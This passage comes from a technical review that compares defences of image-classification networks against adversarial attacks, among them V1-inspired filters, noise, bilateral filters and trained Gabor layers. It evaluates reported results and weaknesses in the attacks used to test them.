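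| Filters | Noise | Clean accuracy lost to the noise (points) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | V1 noise | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| VOneBlock | variance equal to the response | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| VOneBlock | uniform, 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Random | V1 noise | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Random | uniform, 0.35 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Scattering | variance equal to the response | 17.9 | 4.1 |
| Scattering | uniform, 0.10 | 20.2 | 20.7 |

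Uniform noise barely affected the V1 network, so it would not be expected to protect it. With Su and Kempe's settings, V1 noise has a standard deviation of 0.76 even on a silent neuron, and more on an active one. The strongest uniform noise they tried was 0.35, less than half of that. The VOneBlock also has about 34 times as many outputs as the scattering transform on these pictures, so the later layers have far more outputs to average over. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Gabor filters need V1's kind of noise. On ImageNet, at small budgets, uniform noise of matched strength worked almost as well as V1 noise.

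The result for wavelets is more convincing. Uniform noise and noise proportional to the response reduced the scattering network's clean accuracy by similar amounts, but accuracy under attack was five times as high with uniform noise. This may be because proportional noise disappears wherever the response is zero, leaving noise-free outputs for an attacker to exploit. V1 noise avoids this because its formula includes spontaneous activity. Su and Kempe didn't try the full V1 formula on wavelets, so this explanation is untested.

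Adding V1 noise to the network with random filters barely reduced its clean accuracy, and the version without noise was slightly more robust, at 2.4%. Stronger noise might have made it more robust, but uniform noise reduced its clean accuracy by 4.1 points, not much less than V1 noise reduced the VOneBlock's, and accuracy under PGD stayed at zero. This is moderate evidence that the choice of filters matters, though it can't show whether they have to resemble V1's.

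### Noise with bilateral filters

A much simpler front end adds noise to the pixels and then smooths the picture. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*. A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$I'(p)=\frac{1}{W_p}\sum_q I(q)\;G_s(\|p-q\|)\;G_r(|I(p)-I(q)|)$$

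where $G_s$ gives more weight to nearby pixels, $G_r$ gives more weight to pixels of similar colour, and $W_p$ makes the weights add up to one. At the edge of a black cat on a white sofa, a black pixel averages mostly with other black pixels, so the edge stays sharp while the fur becomes smoother. The noise is heavy, with a standard deviation of 0.18, or about 46 grey levels.

Their mathematical argument concerns the shape of the region where a network goes wrong. Around an image, within the attacker's reach $r$, there is some volume $V_a$ of altered images that a person would label correctly and the network would not. An ideal filter leaves clean images alone and shrinks every change. If it halves them, an attacker with a budget of eight grey levels can deliver only four to the network. The filter then fails only if the harmful region comes close to the original image. The cheapest way for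 a region to do this is to send in a thin filament, which takes a volume of

$$V_a>r\,(1-\lambda_{\min})\,A$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the filter shrinks a change, so $r(1-\lambda_{\min})$ is the length of the filament. $A$ is the cross-section of the thinnest possible filament, given how sharply the network's boundary can bend.

Noise has the opposite weakness, because it easily moves an attacked image out of a thin filament but not out of a thick ball. To defeat both defences, a harmful region would have to be both close to the image and thick. If its volume is fixed, extending it towards the image leaves less volume for thickness.

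The argument explains why the two defences could complement each other, but doesn't establish that they do in a real network. Stalder and colleagues didn't measure the shape of any harmful region, and real bilateral filters change clean images. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are better evidence. For these, the researchers used EfficientNet-B0 with ordinary training, and applied the noise and ten rounds of filtering during both training and testing.

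| Front end | Clean (%) | L∞ attack, single passes (%) | L∞ attack, averaged gradients (%) | L2 attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 11.9 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 | 49.6 |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 | 58.5 |

The L∞ attacks had a budget of about 8/255. Under the attack with averaged gradients, the filter alone gained 1.0 point and noise alone gained 11.8, but together they gained 18.7. The combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains under all five attacks except the L2 attack.

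A gain like this can arise even if the parts don't interact. Suppose an ordinary network fails at a change of one grey level, a filter doubles the change needed, and noise multiplies it by five. Together they multiply it by ten. If changes of up to eight grey levels are allowed, only the network with both defences succeeds. Each part multiplies the change needed by the same factor with or without the other, but a table of accuracies would show a large interaction. The 2020 finding that noise contributes more than twice as much when V1 filters are present could also arise this way.

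The interaction also disappeared on ImageNet10, a set of ten ImageNet categories. Under the averaged attack, the filter alone scored 28.1%, noise alone 36.1%, and the two combined 37.1%. Stalder and colleagues suspect that each defence was already close to the best it could achieve.

Yue and colleagues' experiments with a retinal filter also hint that the type of filter matters. Training with random black and white pixels helped networks with their filter, but did little or nothing for networks that used JPEG compression or coarser colour values instead. Since their attacks did not take the filter into account, this could reflect differences in masking.

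### Savings in training, and stronger attacks

Stalder and colleagues also combined their front end with adversarial training. Adding the front end to an adversarially trained Wide ResNet (a broader relative of ResNet) raised its accuracy under standard AutoAttack at 8/255 from 64.4% to 73.1%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Their largest network reached 74.3%, compared with the previous record of 73.7%, using about half as many parameters and about 35% of the training computation. Across networks of different sizes, they estimate that the front end gives the same robustness with 15% to 50% of the usual training computation. Ten rounds of filtering add less than 0.01% to the computation in their largest network.

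Standard AutoAttack is the wrong version for a network with random noise. Under the version that averages gradients, the largest network scored 73.0%, slightly below the old record, and its clean accuracy was 90.1% against 93.7%. The estimated savings also rest on the standard version, so they are probably too high. They would still be large, because 73.0% is close to the record.

The attacks on the small networks were weaker than those on the VOneNet. The averaged attack used only two noisy passes per gradient, yet it halved the noisy networks' accuracy compared with the attack without averaging. More passes might lower their accuracy further.

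Stalder and colleagues designed one adaptive attack, which leaves out the noise and computes the perturbation through the bilateral filters alone. At the usual budget, the front end still improved the robust accuracy of the Wide ResNets by at least 5.5 points under every attack, including this one. Under this attack, though, its growing advantage at larger budgets mostly disappeared, and they suspect that the filter had been masking gradients. They justify the attack on the grounds that the filtered clean picture is the average output of the front end. That would be true of an ordinary blur, but a bilateral filter's weights depend on the pixels, so its average output over noisy pictures can differ from its output on the clean one. The attack also took only ten steps, so it may have missed some harmful perturbations.

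### Noise shaped by the perturbation

The correlated noise that Preble and colleagues added to a small network also differs from V1 noise in that its strength doesn't depend on a neuron's current response. They measured how a perturbation moves all the responses in a layer, and drew noise with the same pattern:

$$\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,aC),\qquad C=\operatorname{Cov}(h'-h)$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the layer's responses to a clean picture and its altered version, and $a$ sets the overall strength. Suppose blur tends to weaken two neurons together. The noise then also raises or lowers them together, and the later layers learn to rely on the difference between the two, which blur leaves mostly intact. Independent noise would disturb that difference just as much as the shared part.

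This correlated noise clearly outperformed independent noise when Preble and colleagues added it after the second convolutional layer, but not when they added it after the first, which is nearer to where the VOneBlock adds its noise. At a budget of 0.1, correlated noise scored 49%, independent noise with the same strength on every unit scored 50%, and independent noise with varying strength across units scored 56%. Copying V1's correlations into the VOneBlock might therefore protect less against attacks than the second-layer results suggest.

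Noise modelled on one white-box attack protected about equally well against the others. Noise modelled on the effect of random pixel noise worked nearly as well at low attack budgets and slightly better at high ones. Protection transferred less well between everyday corruptions. Noise modelled on motion blur helped with motion blur but hardly with anything else, so a single fixed noise pattern is unlikely to fix the VOneNet's problems with fog and contrast. Adversarial training was considerably better than correlated noise against PGD at a budget of 0.1, with 74% accuracy compared with 57%. The study doesn't describe averaging gradients in its attacks, so its accuracy figures for noisy networks may be too high.

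### Gabor filters with trained parameters

If V1's filter parameters are important, letting training choose them should reduce robustness. In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019) built layers whose filters must be Gabor functions but whose frequency, phase, window size and shape are learned. Only the angles are fixed, at even intervals, and no noise is added. The table gives accuracy under a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten restarts.

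| Network and pictures | Ordinary, 2/255 (%) | Gabor, 2/255 (%) | Ordinary, 8/255 (%) | Gabor, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 30.1 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 27.2 | 31.1 | 18.5 | 25.8 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet, house numbers | 40.3 | 49.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The gains for VGG16 are large, but the baseline is suspicious. An ordinary undefended network should score about zero at 8/255, and this one kept 23.6%. Something probably weakened the attack, perhaps a loss so close to zero that the gradients vanished. On the Wide ResNets, where the attack worked properly, trained Gabor filters added 4 to 9 points at 2/255 and almost nothing at 8/255, the same pattern as the VOneNet's.

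Pérez and colleagues then added a term to the loss that limits how much a filter can amplify a change in its input. The term narrows the filter's window, in the extreme case to a single pixel, which is nothing like a V1 receptive field. This usually improved robustness a little more, by 0.6 points for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Combined with adversarial training, these layers raised VGG16 from 42.0% to 44.0%.

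The study shows that Gabor filters can help a little against small attacks, even without noise or data from monkeys. It doesn't show that trained parameters are better than V1's, because it has no network with fixed biological parameters and it replaced three layers of VGG16 instead of one.

### A general recipe or biological detail

The V1 model may be one instance of a more general method, which is to pass the image through a first stage that doesn't amplify small changes and to add noise that the later layers can't easily remove. Scattering wavelets with uniform noise fit this description, and so does the bilateral filter. This interpretation would also explain why Piper and colleagues could remove the VOneBlock from an EVNet and lose almost nothing, since the fixed retinal filters and their noise remained.

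The other reading is that biological detail still adds something. Dapello and colleagues got less than half of the VOneNet's gain when they added V1 noise to an ordinary ResNet50, and Su and Kempe found that random filters failed. Chen and colleagues found that randomly silencing units during training did not substantially help ordinary networks recognise noisy digits, on which their detailed V1 model did well. These controls are evidence against adding noise to an arbitrary network, but none of them compares V1's filters with well-designed filters from another source.

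The first reading fits the evidence on attacks better. No experiment has shown that V1's measured parameters outperform a sensible alternative under attack, and in Su and Kempe's comparison the alternative performed much better. The case for biological detail is somewhat stronger on common corruptions, where V1's mixture of filters outperformed a uniform mixture by one or two points. Su and Kempe did not test common corruptions.

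A decisive experiment would compare five front ends on ImageNet-sized pictures at equal clean accuracy: V1's Gabor filters, uniformly sampled Gabor filters, scattering wavelets, random filters and a plain blur. All would have the same back-end and the same number of outputs. The experimenter would raise the noise in each network until clean accuracy fell to the same level, say 70%, trying both V1-type and uniform noise. The same attacks would then be run on every network, with gradients averaged over many noise samples and budgets from a quarter of a grey level to four grey levels. If V1's filters gave more robustness than the wavelets and the uniformly sampled filters, the biological measurements would be contributing to it. If those three tied and only the random filters did worse, the benefit would come from oriented filtering rather than from the monkey data.
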